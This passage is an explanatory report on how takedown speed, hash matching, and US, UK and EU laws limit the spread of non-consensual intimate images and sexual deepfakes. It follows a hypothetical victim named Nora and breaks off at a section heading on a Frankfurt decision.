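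Engagement with Facebook posts also has a long tail. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, followed posts from news and entertainment pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025). With a three-hour half-life, the formula gives about 0.002% of engagement still to come after 48 hours, but the measured share was 16.5%. Posts seem to get a burst of interest followed by a trickle, and some last much longer than others.

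Still, Edelson and colleagues estimate that Facebook's actual removals prevented only 24% to 30% of the engagement the removed posts would eventually have received. They used a model to predict each post's eventual engagement, then subtracted what it had received before removal. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result is weak evidence of how Facebook handles intimate images.

Some of the same researchers had found a similar figure for US news pages around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In the weeks before the attack, removed posts lasted a median of 21 hours, and Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimate that removal prevented 21% of their engagement. Facebook announced stricter rules on 11 January and began removing older posts the next day. In that period, removals more than 30 hours after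 posting prevented only 0.6%. These estimates are probably a little high, because the researchers' software checked each post only once a day and missed any engagement between its last check and the removal.

A few viral posts accounted for much of the exposure. Of the 3,843 posts removed before the attack, the 61 that had gone viral had drawn 45% of the engagement. In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained 1,583 interactions on average and an ordinary one gained 7.5. In an extreme case in January 2024, an X user posted AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) reports that the post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before it disappeared.

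To prevent as many views as possible, a service would therefore review the most popular posts first, and Nora's picture, with perhaps a few thousand views, would be reviewed later.

### Modelling how posts spread

People who see a post may share it or post responses, so removing it early can also prevent later posts. Schneider and Rizoiu, in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), estimated this effect with a self-exciting model, in which each post temporarily raises the rate at which new ones appear.

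Let n be the average number of further harmful posts that one harmful post triggers directly. Each of those triggers n more, and so on. If n is below 1, the chain dies out after 1/(1 − n) posts on average, including the first. If the service removes every harmful post after a set delay, each has less time to trigger others, and n falls to a lower value, m. The share of harmful posts avoided is

(n − m)/(1 − m)

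The researchers fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 on two topics, 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or a close variant. For a typical stretch of the #climatescam discussion, n was 0.75, so one post led to four in all. They calculate that removal at 24 hours would prevent 29% of the harmful posts, which implies that n falls to about 0.65 and the average chain shortens to about 2.8 posts. For #americafirst, n was 0.44, and they calculate that removal would prevent 13% of the harmful posts.

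Typical half-lives on the two topics were only about 7 and 14 minutes, so the simple formula would predict that removal prevents almost no exposure. The model predicts a larger effect because it includes a long tail of late responses, and because a small cut in direct responses compounds along the chain. Removal helps most with the posts that spread most, even though they also do more damage before removal.

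These percentages measure posts, not views, and they hold only if the service also removes each harmful follow-on post within the same delay. A network that removed only the reported post would prevent fewer harmful posts. The model also treats harmful and harmless tweets on a topic as if they spread in the same way. Schneider and Rizoiu took 24 hours as the limit under EU rules, but those rules set no fixed deadline.

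Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated a whole network instead. Their model has 10,006 accounts joined by about 1.8 million follower links, taken from real Twitter data. At each step an account may post something new or reshare something from its feed, favoring recent, popular and appealing posts. A small share of posts are illegal, and the simulated service removes each of these with a fixed probability per step. The researchers set this probability to produce a chosen average delay. They ran the simulation 70 times without removals and 70 times for each delay, from two hours to two years.

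| Average time online before removal | Effect on illegal content |
|---|---|
| Under about 9 hours | 95% to 100% less of it in feeds, with a similar drop in views and in people reached |
| 1 day | About 60% fewer views and people reached |
| More than 46 days | Negligible |

The one-day result is much more favourable than the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated for real removals at a median of 21 hours. Part of the gap is probably because the simulated service is as likely to remove a post in its first hour as in any later one, so when removal takes one day on average, about 22% of removals happen within six hours. The simulation also measures views, while the Facebook study measured engagement.

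Truong and colleagues had no data on how appealing illegal posts are, so they assumed these posts were as appealing as any others. If people find illegal posts more engaging, delays do more damage than they do in the simulation. The simulation also leaves out recommendations from accounts a user doesn't follow. It assumes that a removed post disappears from every feed and that nobody has saved the picture to post it again.

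The researchers compared these results with the delays that platforms declared to the EU database for 2024, measured from posting. The estimated averages ranged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 on YouTube, and TikTok's average for intimate images was also 6 days. But platforms report that they typically act within a day of being notified, so most of the delay seems to come before anyone has reported the post, when a legal deadline has no effect.

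In the earlier example, Nora reported the picture 48 hours after it went up, and the network deleted it 60 hours after her report. By the formula, with Instagram's half-life of about 18 hours, 16% of the views were still to come when she reported it and under 2% when the network deleted it. Even if the network had deleted the picture as soon as she reported it, it would have prevented only 16% of the exposure.

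### Blocking copies

Hash matching can do better because a blocked upload counts in the formula as a removal at hour zero, which prevents 100% of the views whatever the half-life.

Suppose Nora's picture would draw 10,000 views on the first network, with a half-life of 24 hours. Removing it after 24 hours instead of 48 prevents 5,000 views instead of 2,500. Now suppose people try to repost it ten times, and each copy would draw 1,000 views before its own removal. Blocking eight of them prevents 8,000 views, more than three times the 2,500 gained by faster removal. A quick decision on the first post also puts its hash on the list sooner, which blocks more re-uploads, although matching will miss some altered copies.

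The best-documented case is the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that the live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views and that the video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

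Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* reports that in the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. About 80% of the copies Facebook caught that day therefore never appeared on its services. The share of all attempted uploads that it blocked must have been lower, because the count leaves out copies Facebook hadn't found.

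If Facebook had deleted the original the instant it appeared, it would have prevented about 4,000 views of that post. If the 300,000 copies that got through had drawn only one view each, they would have had 75 times as many. Neither company statement gives the copies' actual views. Blocking 1.2 million uploads probably prevented far more exposure than a faster first removal could have, unless that removal had come before anyone saved the video. Some of the blocked uploads may have been repeated attempts by the same people, so blocking could have prevented well under 1.2 million extra posts.

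Copies kept appearing after the first day. Facebook's total later reached 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*. Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video and shared them through GIFCT's database.

Ending a live stream very quickly can do little on its own to limit exposure, as a similar attack in Buffalo, New York, showed in 2022. The stream lasted less than two minutes and had at most 28 viewers, yet footage reached millions of people, according to Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack Implications for Online Safety*. The footage drew more than 3 million views on the video site Streamable before its removal, New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported.

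Most intimate images are copied far less often than this. Both attacks were world news, and some people reposted the Christchurch video to condemn it. Nora may face only a few re-uploads, but if each one reaches a new audience, blocking them may still help her more than removing a post a few hours sooner when most of its eventual viewers have already seen it.

### Who sees it, and for how long

All of these studies weight every view, interaction or post equally, but the harm to a victim of a sexual deepfake depends heavily on who sees it. Ten views by her colleagues might hurt her more than 5,000 by strangers she will never meet. A post in a workplace group chat could do most of its damage with an audience too small to show up in any of these models.

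Suppose ten people a month find Nora's picture on the forum by searching for her name. Over five years that is 600 views, far fewer than the 10,000 on the first network, but many would come from people with a reason to look her up, such as a prospective employer or a new partner. If a search engine delisted the page after three months, it could prevent up to 570 of those views, or 95%, even though three months would be far too late for a post in a social network feed.

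Some evidence suggests that certain kinds of content keep an audience this long. *Whose Advantage?* (2022), a study of YouTube videos on controversial topics, found that most were still drawing views towards the end of a 120-day period, while tweets about them had usually stopped much sooner. Graffius puts the average half-life of a blog post at about two years. That estimate is rough, and a forum page may fade differently, but if Nora's page faded at that rate, removing it a year after the acquaintance posted it would still prevent about 70% of its views.

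## Are the 48-hour removal laws being enforced?

Since 19 May 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to seek penalties from platforms that leave reported intimate images online for more than 48 hours. It has sent letters and opened a complaint site, but no lawsuit or settlement over the removal duty had come to light by early December. A similar UK duty took effect on 29 June 2026. Ofcom, the UK regulator, has since opened two investigations into how services deal with intimate image abuse, but both are under older duties.

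### What the US law requires

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Section 2 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Section 3 gave platforms a year to set up a way for people to request removal.

A service can fall under Section 3 in two ways, according to the FTC's (2026) template for its warning letters. It may serve the public and mainly provide a place for material that users create, such as messages, videos or games, as does the social network where the acquaintance posted Nora's picture. Or it may publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business, as the forum does. The Act excludes email, companies that provide internet access, and sites that mainly carry material their owners have selected, such as a news site with a comment section. This last exclusion doesn't apply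 to sites that regularly deal in non-consensual intimate images.

Search engines probably fall outside Section 3 because they don't mainly provide a forum for users' posts. If so, Nora has to rely on Google's own policy to get the forum page out of its results.

*Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Orrick, lists four parts of a valid request. Nora has to sign the request, physically or electronically, give enough information for the platform to find the picture, state briefly that she believes in good faith that someone published it without her consent, and add her contact details. Someone she has authorised can send the request for her. The list doesn't include an identity document.

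The platform then has to remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. In its advice to businesses, the FTC (2026) omits this qualification and tells platforms to remove duplicates within 48 hours.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Under the FTC's general rules, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so leaving one picture up for ten days past the deadline could cost a platform about $531,000. X counted 76,392 reports of non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024. If all of them had been valid requests under the Act and X had missed the deadline for 1%, the maximum penalty would have been about $41 million, not counting any extra days.

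A platform that removes most reported pictures on time but misses one may not owe a penalty. The Act penalises failure to "reasonably comply", and to win a civil penalty the FTC generally has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rules.

### Does "identical" cover an altered copy?

The Act doesn't define "identical". On the strictest reading, it covers only files that a cryptographic hash would match, which leaves out copies that a network has compressed or resized. A looser reading would cover any copy that looks the same, and a perceptual hash with a strict match threshold could find those. Even that reading doesn't clearly cover a copy that someone has cropped or captioned.

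Suppose the network holds ten other copies of Nora's picture. Three are the same file, five differ only because of compression, and two have a caption across the bottom. The network would have to remove three copies under the strictest reading and eight under the looser one. Nora would have to find and report the rest herself. If the acquaintance makes a second deepfake from the same portrait, the new image isn't a copy under either reading.

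The word "known" could limit the duty even more. A company that never searches for copies might argue that it doesn't know of any. The FTC could answer that a company that has a hashing tool but doesn't use it hasn't made reasonable efforts. Orrick, a law firm, advises companies to consider whether their tools are good enough, and mentions perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies. This advice is cautious and doesn't mean that the Act requires perceptual hashing. A court would have to settle the point, which can't happen without a lawsuit.

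The UK Parliament chose broader wording. Section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires a service to remove the reported picture and any other content it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same". That probably covers all ten copies in the example, including those with captions. However, the duty extends only to copies the provider has identified, so the same question arises about a company that doesn't look for them.

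### Letters, complaints and no lawsuit

About a week before the US deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of it. They included social networks such as Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit, as well as Apple, Amazon and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, according to an FTC press release (2026). Such letters also make it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know about the law.

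On 19 May the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can complain about a platform that ignored a valid request or has no removal process. The site is easy to confuse with Take It Down, NCMEC's hashing service for young people. The FTC's site collects evidence against platforms but doesn't take pictures down, so if Nora complains there on Friday about a picture that should have come down on Thursday, she still needs the network to remove it.

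The next day, the agency sent warning letters to 12 websites that offer "nudify" tools, according to Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance*. FTC staff believed the sites were covered platforms and had no process for requesting removal. In the letters, the agency told the companies to comply immediately and contact it within 48 hours about their plans, but made no formal finding that they had broken the law. The agency didn't name the sites, so outsiders can't check whether they have since added a removal request form.

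A removal form on a nudify site would help few victims, because the tool gives the picture to its customer, and the person shown rarely knows which site made it or whether the site kept a copy. Nora could use the form only if she found out which app her acquaintance had used. The FTC started with missing forms, perhaps because they are easier to prove. It can confirm that a form is missing by looking at the site, but to prove a late removal it needs to know when a victim sent her request and whether the picture was still online 48 hours later.

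Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in the UK to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people.

In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency doesn't seem to have published how many it has received. It has said it is monitoring platforms and investigating violations. Federal investigations often stay confidential for longer than the six and a half months that had passed by early December, so the lack of a lawsuit could mean that cases are coming, that platforms are mostly complying, or that the agency has put its effort elsewhere.

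Repeating the 2024 reporting test on X would help to tell these apart. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a number and send updates to the person who made it, which could also produce useful records. If Nora's request has a number and a date, she can show the agency when the 48 hours ran out.

Prosecutors have moved faster with the criminal part of the Act. By mid-June, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had announced two arrests, and the Justice Department had seized websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence in a case under the Act. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing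 Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). The Act's maximum sentence for publishing an intimate image of an adult is two years, so his other offences probably account for most of the 15 years.

### The UK's 48-hour duty

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received royal assent on 29 April, added the UK's removal deadline to the Online Safety Act 2023, the country's main law on internet platforms. Only some parts of the 2026 Act came into force on 29 June (DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). They included section 100, which contains the removal duty.

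A person has to make what the Act calls an "intimate image content report". Nora would have to identify the picture, give her contact details, and declare that the picture is an intimate image shared without consent, that she is the person shown, and that her report is true as far as she knows and made in good faith. Someone acting on her behalf can make the report instead.

These requirements help to settle when the UK's 48 hours begin. In the earlier example, Nora's first report on Wednesday left out a detail that she supplied on Thursday afternoon, and the picture came down on Friday evening. If the Act requires that detail, as it does her contact details, the 48 hours began on Thursday and the network met the deadline. If only the network's form required it, the 48 hours probably began on Wednesday and the network was 12 hours late.

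Unlike Section 3 of the US Act, the UK duty clearly covers search engines. They have 48 hours to stop reported content from appearing in their results. Even if the forum's owner ignores her, Nora could report the forum page to a search engine under the law as well as under the company's own policy.

The UK duty also differs in requiring a service to run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to remove reported pictures within 48 hours. Ofcom would therefore examine how the service handles reports in general, and one late removal wouldn't necessarily be a breach. This approach suits a regulator that oversees thousands of services, but Nora can't assume that Ofcom will take up her case.

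Companies that fail to act could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue or have their services blocked in the UK, according to a UK government press release. A criminal penalty can also apply, but only after Ofcom has investigated, found a breach and issued a formal decision telling the provider what to do about intimate images. Someone who has received such a decision and fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, which Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes as personal criminal liability.

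IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* suggests that even a 48-hour limit may not be enough. On a fast-moving service, most people who will see a post have seen it within a few hours. A day spent looking for the removal request form may therefore harm a victim more than a shorter deadline would help.

### Ofcom's measure on hash matching

In May 2026 Ofcom also added hash matching against intimate image abuse to its codes of practice, which set out how services can meet their legal duties. Hash matching doesn't depend on a report from the victim. Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) recommends using a shared database such as StopNCII. The measure took effect on 30 September.

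The measure is a recommendation, so a service can choose another method that also meets its duties. But a company that does neither risks an investigation. On 9 September, three weeks before the measure took effect, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme to check what high-risk services were doing, with a focus on adult sites and instant messaging.

By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several had taken steps to comply and were setting up StopNCII matching. That day, Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it didn't name because of the nature of the sites. It is examining whether they took proportionate measures to keep illegal intimate images away from users, to reduce the risk of abuse, and to remove images quickly once they knew about them.

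Ofcom based these investigations on sections 10(2) and 10(3) of the Online Safety Act. It doesn't list section 10(3A), which contains the 48-hour duty, as a basis for the programme. The cases may show how seriously Ofcom takes hash matching, but they probably won't show whether platforms are meeting the new deadline.

Several other services responded by blocking visitors from the UK. If the forum did this, Nora's colleagues in Manchester would no longer come across the picture in an ordinary search, which might spare her a good deal. But the picture would stay online for everyone else, and people in the UK could still reach it through software that hides their location. Nora might also find it harder to check whether it was still there. Ofcom says it is monitoring the blocks, but it would be generous to call them successful enforcement, because they don't remove any copies.

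Ofcom plans to contact more small, high-risk services and offer resources to help them adopt hash matching. Researchers attribute most of the harm to small sites, so this work may matter more to victims than another letter to a large network.

### Will platforms remove lawful pictures too?

Critics mainly worry that companies risk much more by leaving a reported picture up than by removing it. The US Act protects a platform from legal claims if it removes a picture in good faith because the picture appears unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful. The Act doesn't give the same protection to a platform that refuses a request in good faith. It also gives the person who posted the picture no way to contest its removal, and Section 3 has no penalty for a false request.

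Under US copyright law, which also relies on removal requests, someone whose post is taken down can send a counter-notice, and someone who knowingly makes a false claim can be liable for the damage.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, opposed the Act before Congress passed it, partly for these reasons. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of intimate image abuse, welcomed the new criminal offence but not every part of the removal process. It warned that people could misuse the process by filing false reports that bury genuine ones, and that companies on good terms with the government might feel free to ignore requests. President Trump added to concerns about political misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself too, because he said nobody was treated worse online.

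Adult performers are especially exposed to false removal requests. Their pictures are sexual and show identifiable people, and a moderator can't tell from a picture whether the performer agreed to its publication. A hostile former partner could sign a request in a performer's name. Someone who wants to suppress a news story could also request the removal of a news photograph that includes nudity.

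How far companies will go depends on how likely a penalty seems. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability q that a request is genuine. Let F be the penalty for wrongly refusing a genuine request, r the chance that the FTC ever imposes it, and C the cost to the company of removing a lawful picture, such as an annoyed user. Removal is the cheaper choice when

q > C / (C + rF)

The results below are for C = $10 and F = $53,088. The $10 is invented, but the pattern would be similar for other small amounts.

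| Chance of a penalty for a wrong refusal | Expected penalty | Removal is cheaper if the request is at least this likely to be genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $53,088 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $53 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.53 | 95% |

A company that expected certain punishment would remove almost anything on request. If it thought punishment very unlikely, it would keep most doubtful pictures up and might ignore many genuine requests. The FTC hasn't publicly penalised anyone under Section 3, so companies may be closer to the bottom row than critics of the Act feared. The calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing each request, which encourages companies to decide without looking. When a penalty is likely, this makes them more inclined to remove the picture.

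The good-faith clause may add little to this pressure. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, already protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove. Without the clause, platforms would still have an incentive to remove content to avoid a fine.

Supporters answer that the older system left too much harmful content up. Their best-known example is Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate made fake nudes of her. Snapchat removed them only months later, after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. The 2024 test on X also supports this view, since X acted only on the copyright reports. But all the pictures in that test looked like non-consensual nudes, so it can't show how often X would have removed a lawful picture.

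They can also argue that wrongly leaving a picture up does more harm than wrongly taking one down. A performer whose picture comes down by mistake may lose income for a few days, but can often post it again. If a company wrongly leaves Nora's picture up, people may save and copy it, and later removal won't undo that. This argument is strong for a single mistake but weaker if someone sends false requests against the same performer every week, because repeated removals can destroy a business.

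UK law has more checks. A provider can refuse a report if it considers that the content isn't an illegally shared intimate image, or that the reporter isn't the person shown or acting for them. The requirement for a report to include a declaration of good faith seems to have been added late. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), published on 20 March, lists what a report would have to contain without mentioning the declaration, but the bill included it by the time it became law in April.

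The memorandum also explains why ministers wanted the power to change the reporting rules later. They expected that experience might show a need for more evidence or further declarations, to balance fast protection for victims with fairness to providers and other users. Requiring proof of identity, for example, would make it harder for a stranger to impersonate a performer, but Nora would have to send her passport to the forum that is publishing her fake nudes.

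Even in the UK, the person who reported a picture gets more help with a dispute than the person who posted it. Services must run an expedited complaints process for people who have made an intimate image report, but someone whose lawful picture was removed must use the ordinary process.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of false or abusive requests under either law. This is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the US Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, accept or refuse, or to tell people why their pictures were removed.

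In the first half of 2025, Reddit acted on about half of the reports it received of non-consensual intimate media. If that share rises sharply after May 2026, the law is probably changing Reddit's decisions. Readers would still need a sample of the removed posts to tell how many of the extra removals were mistakes.

### One picture, its copies or the next upload

The laws also differ in how much of the problem they make a company deal with.

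| | US Act, Section 3 | UK 48-hour duty | Ofcom's hash-matching measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A valid request | A report by or for the person shown | A match with a listed hash |
| Reported picture | Remove within 48 hours | Remove within 48 hours | Judge whether a matching picture is illegal |
| Other copies on the same service | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | Remove copies the service identifies as substantially the same | Detect copies within the match threshold |
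| A re-upload next month | Probably needs a new request | Probably needs a new report | Detect it, if the hash is on the list |
| Copies on other services | A new request to each | A new report to each | Detect them on services that use the same list |

Suppose people repost Nora's picture ten times on a network where attention halves every 24 hours, and each copy would draw 1,000 views if nobody removed it. Nora reports each copy a day after it appears, and the network takes the full 48 hours to remove it. The network has met the deadline, but each copy has already had 87.5% of its views, so the ten removals prevent only 1,250 views. If hash matching had blocked eight of the ten uploads, it would have prevented 8,000 views, and Nora wouldn't have had to report those eight copies.

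The UK government wants to go further and make one report enough to remove a picture across platforms. In the system it describes, a company would remove the picture, other platforms would remove it at the same time, and software would delete every new upload of it. The 48-hour duty can't do this because it applies to each service separately. Ofcom's measure comes closer, but only for services within its scope that use a shared list.

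Enforcement may still need an official register of intimate images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says ministers have a duty to designate one and names the Revenge Porn Helpline as a possible operator. According to Osborne Clarke, ministers can also require platforms to remove anything on the register and keep users from encountering it, with penalties of up to £3 million. They can also appoint trusted flaggers to report images to platforms and internet access companies and help them decide what counts as an intimate image. If moderators at several networks could rely on one trained assessor's decision, Nora's picture might need only one review.

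A register would also spread mistakes to more platforms. When one network wrongly removes a performer's picture, she can still publish it elsewhere. If the register wrongly listed it, every platform required to follow the register would block it, so she would need a quick way to get the listing removed.

Neither 48-hour duty makes the acquaintance delete the files on his own phone. Under a separate power in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, courts in England and Wales will be able to impose image deletion orders on people convicted of certain intimate image offences. An order could cover other intimate images of the same victim as well as the one that led to the conviction, and ignoring it could mean up to five years in prison. The power isn't in force yet and won't apply to offences committed before it takes effect, so for now it can't help Nora.

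## What can courts and data-protection law make a platform erase?

The US and UK removal deadlines apply only to intimate images. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, so a victim could also use it against a cloned voice or a fabricated speech. It works more slowly than the deadline laws, but some European courts have used it and older rules to address the problem of finding other copies, which the deadline laws leave mostly to the victim.

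### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a *controller* to erase personal data about them. A controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data. Suppose Nora lives in the EU. The deepfake shows her face beside her name, so it is personal data about her even though the scene never happened. The forum's owner is very likely a controller. According to *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), a paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), the acquaintance is one too, because he published the picture to everyone on the internet. It is less clear whether a social network is a controller of what its users post.

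Nora needs one of six grounds for erasure, and the best fit is that the controller is using her data unlawfully. The GDPR generally forbids using data about someone's sex life without their explicit consent. The other grounds cover data the controller no longer needs, withdrawn consent, a successful objection, a legal duty to erase, and data an online service collected from a child with consent.

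There are also five exceptions. A controller can keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archives and research, or for legal claims. The exception for freedom of expression gives little protection to a sexual deepfake of an accountant, but it might strongly protect a satirical fake of a minister. The exception for legal claims could help Nora, because the network could take the picture offline and keep one locked copy as evidence against the acquaintance.

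A controller has to respond to an erasure request without undue delay and within a month, though it can take two more months over a complex request if it tells the person why. According to Secure Privacy's *GDPR Article 17 Right to Erasure*, the month starts the day the request arrives, even if the company hasn't yet checked who sent it. Erasure after a month would prevent little exposure on a social network, but it could still prevent most views of the forum page, because people keep finding it by searching for Nora's name.

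Article 17 also requires a controller that has made data public and must erase them to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 requires the controller to notify everyone to whom it has disclosed the data. If the first network had passed Nora's picture to a partner site, it would have to tell that site. But it wouldn't know about the stranger who took a screenshot, and it couldn't force the forum to act on a message. Nora would still have to pursue the forum's owner separately, if she could identify them.

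### What the EU-wide review found

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) combines their findings. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it "high".

The survey is weak evidence about deepfakes. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received answers from 764, of which 431 were public bodies such as local councils. Social networks weren't listed among the sectors surveyed. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in two years, so many were describing procedures they had never used.

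Some of the seven recurring problems would still matter to Nora. Seventeen authorities found organisations with no proper internal procedure for handling requests, and more than a dozen found organisations that misapplied the exceptions. Some treated an exception as automatic. Online newspapers and similar outlets, for example, had cited freedom of expression when refusing to remove names and photographs, with no record that anyone had weighed it against the person's privacy. Other organisations confused erasing a person's data with closing their account.

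Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. A network might delete Nora's picture from public view but keep it in a backup for months. That does her little harm unless the network restores the backup after a failure, which could put the picture online again. The EDPB expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests so they can repeat the deletions on a restored system.

The review also suggests a partial solution to the delay, which is that a controller can restrict the use of the data while it assesses a request. A network could therefore hide Nora's picture from everyone while a moderator decides, which TikTok and X don't do.

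Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines in the EDPB's examples are much smaller. The Dutch authority fined a company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no system to handle them. Finland's authority fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data too long, and a court later cut the fine to €70,000.

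Orders to erase may help victims more than fines do. Hungary's authority ordered an organisation to delete a video of an altercation without delay, even though the man who complained was a public figure. Finland's authority decided that a person had the right to have internet forum posts removed because they dated from when the person was a minor. These decisions set out what the controller must do, but the EDPB doesn't report whether anyone checked for copies elsewhere. Many complaints end without a formal order because the controller erases the data during the investigation or the two sides settle.

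### Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook: copies of a post already found illegal

EU law protects a company that hosts other people's content from liability if it doesn't know that the content is illegal, or removes it quickly once it finds out. The law also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether an order to remove copies would require such monitoring.

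The case began when a Facebook user shared a news article about the Austrian Greens' refugee policy. The post showed a photograph of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who led the party's group in parliament, and the user added a comment that Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. Glawischnig-Piesczek wanted Facebook to remove the comment, identical posts, and posts that made the same allegations in other words.

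EU law allows a national court to order a host to remove posts identical to one already found illegal, whoever uploaded them, according to the official summary of the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019). The court can also order the removal of *equivalent* posts, which convey essentially the same message and contain the elements named in the order. These orders can apply worldwide, as far as international law permits.

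An order to remove equivalent posts can't cover posts that differ so much from the original that the host has to make its own assessment of each one. The judges had text in mind, but the test suits hash matching well, because a court has already decided that the listed picture is illegal. An order to remove "every fake nude of Nora" would be harder to defend, because the company would have to decide whether each new picture showed her and whether it was fake.

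The ruling allows national courts to make these orders but doesn't require them to. Nora would need a court to find the picture unlawful, and an order against the first network would not bind the forum or the other two networks.

### Russmedia: checks before publication

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advert on Publi24, a Romanian marketplace website, falsely offering a woman's sexual services. It gave her telephone number and included photographs copied from her social media accounts. Russmedia, which owns the site, removed the advert within an hour of her request. By then it had appeared on other websites, where it remained available.

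A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000. A higher court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host, and the next court asked the CJEU for guidance. In December 2025 the CJEU ruled that a marketplace operator like Russmedia is a controller of the personal data in its users' adverts, jointly with the person who posted the advert (Korpisaari, 2026, *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*). The operator therefore can't use the protection for hosts to escape its GDPR duties.

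Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), those duties begin before publication. The operator must identify adverts that contain sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advert unless the advertiser proves that the person explicitly consented or another exemption applies. The operator must also take security measures to stop others from copying such adverts and publishing them unlawfully elsewhere.

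The court treated the advert as sensitive data even though the woman said it was untrue. The same reasoning probably covers a deepfake, which is also a false statement about someone's sex life. If the duties applied in full to the network where the acquaintance posted Nora's picture, the network would have had to ask for proof of her consent before anyone saw it. Refusing to publish it then would have prevented all exposure on that site, whereas Russmedia removed the advert within an hour, too late to stop the copies.

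It isn't clear how far the ruling extends beyond adverts. The law firm Linklaters, in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, sees little in the judgment to exclude ordinary posts on any platform. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law, warns that the ruling could lead companies to remove far more lawful speech. Her *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (2026) argues that the GDPR may now override central parts of the Digital Services Act. Sensitive data also include health, religion and political opinions, so a network that applied the ruling strictly might have to ask for consent before publishing a photograph of someone at a protest or in a hospital bed.

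Hamburg's authority takes a middle position. It believes the ruling can apply to a social network that spreads personal content for its own commercial ends, for example by ranking posts to serve its business. The authority is responsible for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in Germany, so its view may matter in practice, though a court could reject it. The authority wouldn't normally expect a network to check private users' posts in advance without a specific reason, but businesses and organisations would face stricter checks, which could include proving their identity. On this reading, the network would not have had to stop the acquaintance's first post but might have had to stop an advert that used Nora's picture.

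The authority expects more once someone has reported a picture. It argues that a company that may have to look for unreported violations must certainly act against repeats of a reported one. German lawyers call this *notice and sweep*. After one notice, the company searches for posts that are recognisably the same. Hamburg's authority derives this from a controller's general duties, and notes that the CJEU didn't find a right under Article 17 to have future posts prevented. A regulator might therefore find the duty easier to enforce than Nora would.

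### The Frankfurt decision on deepfake adverts

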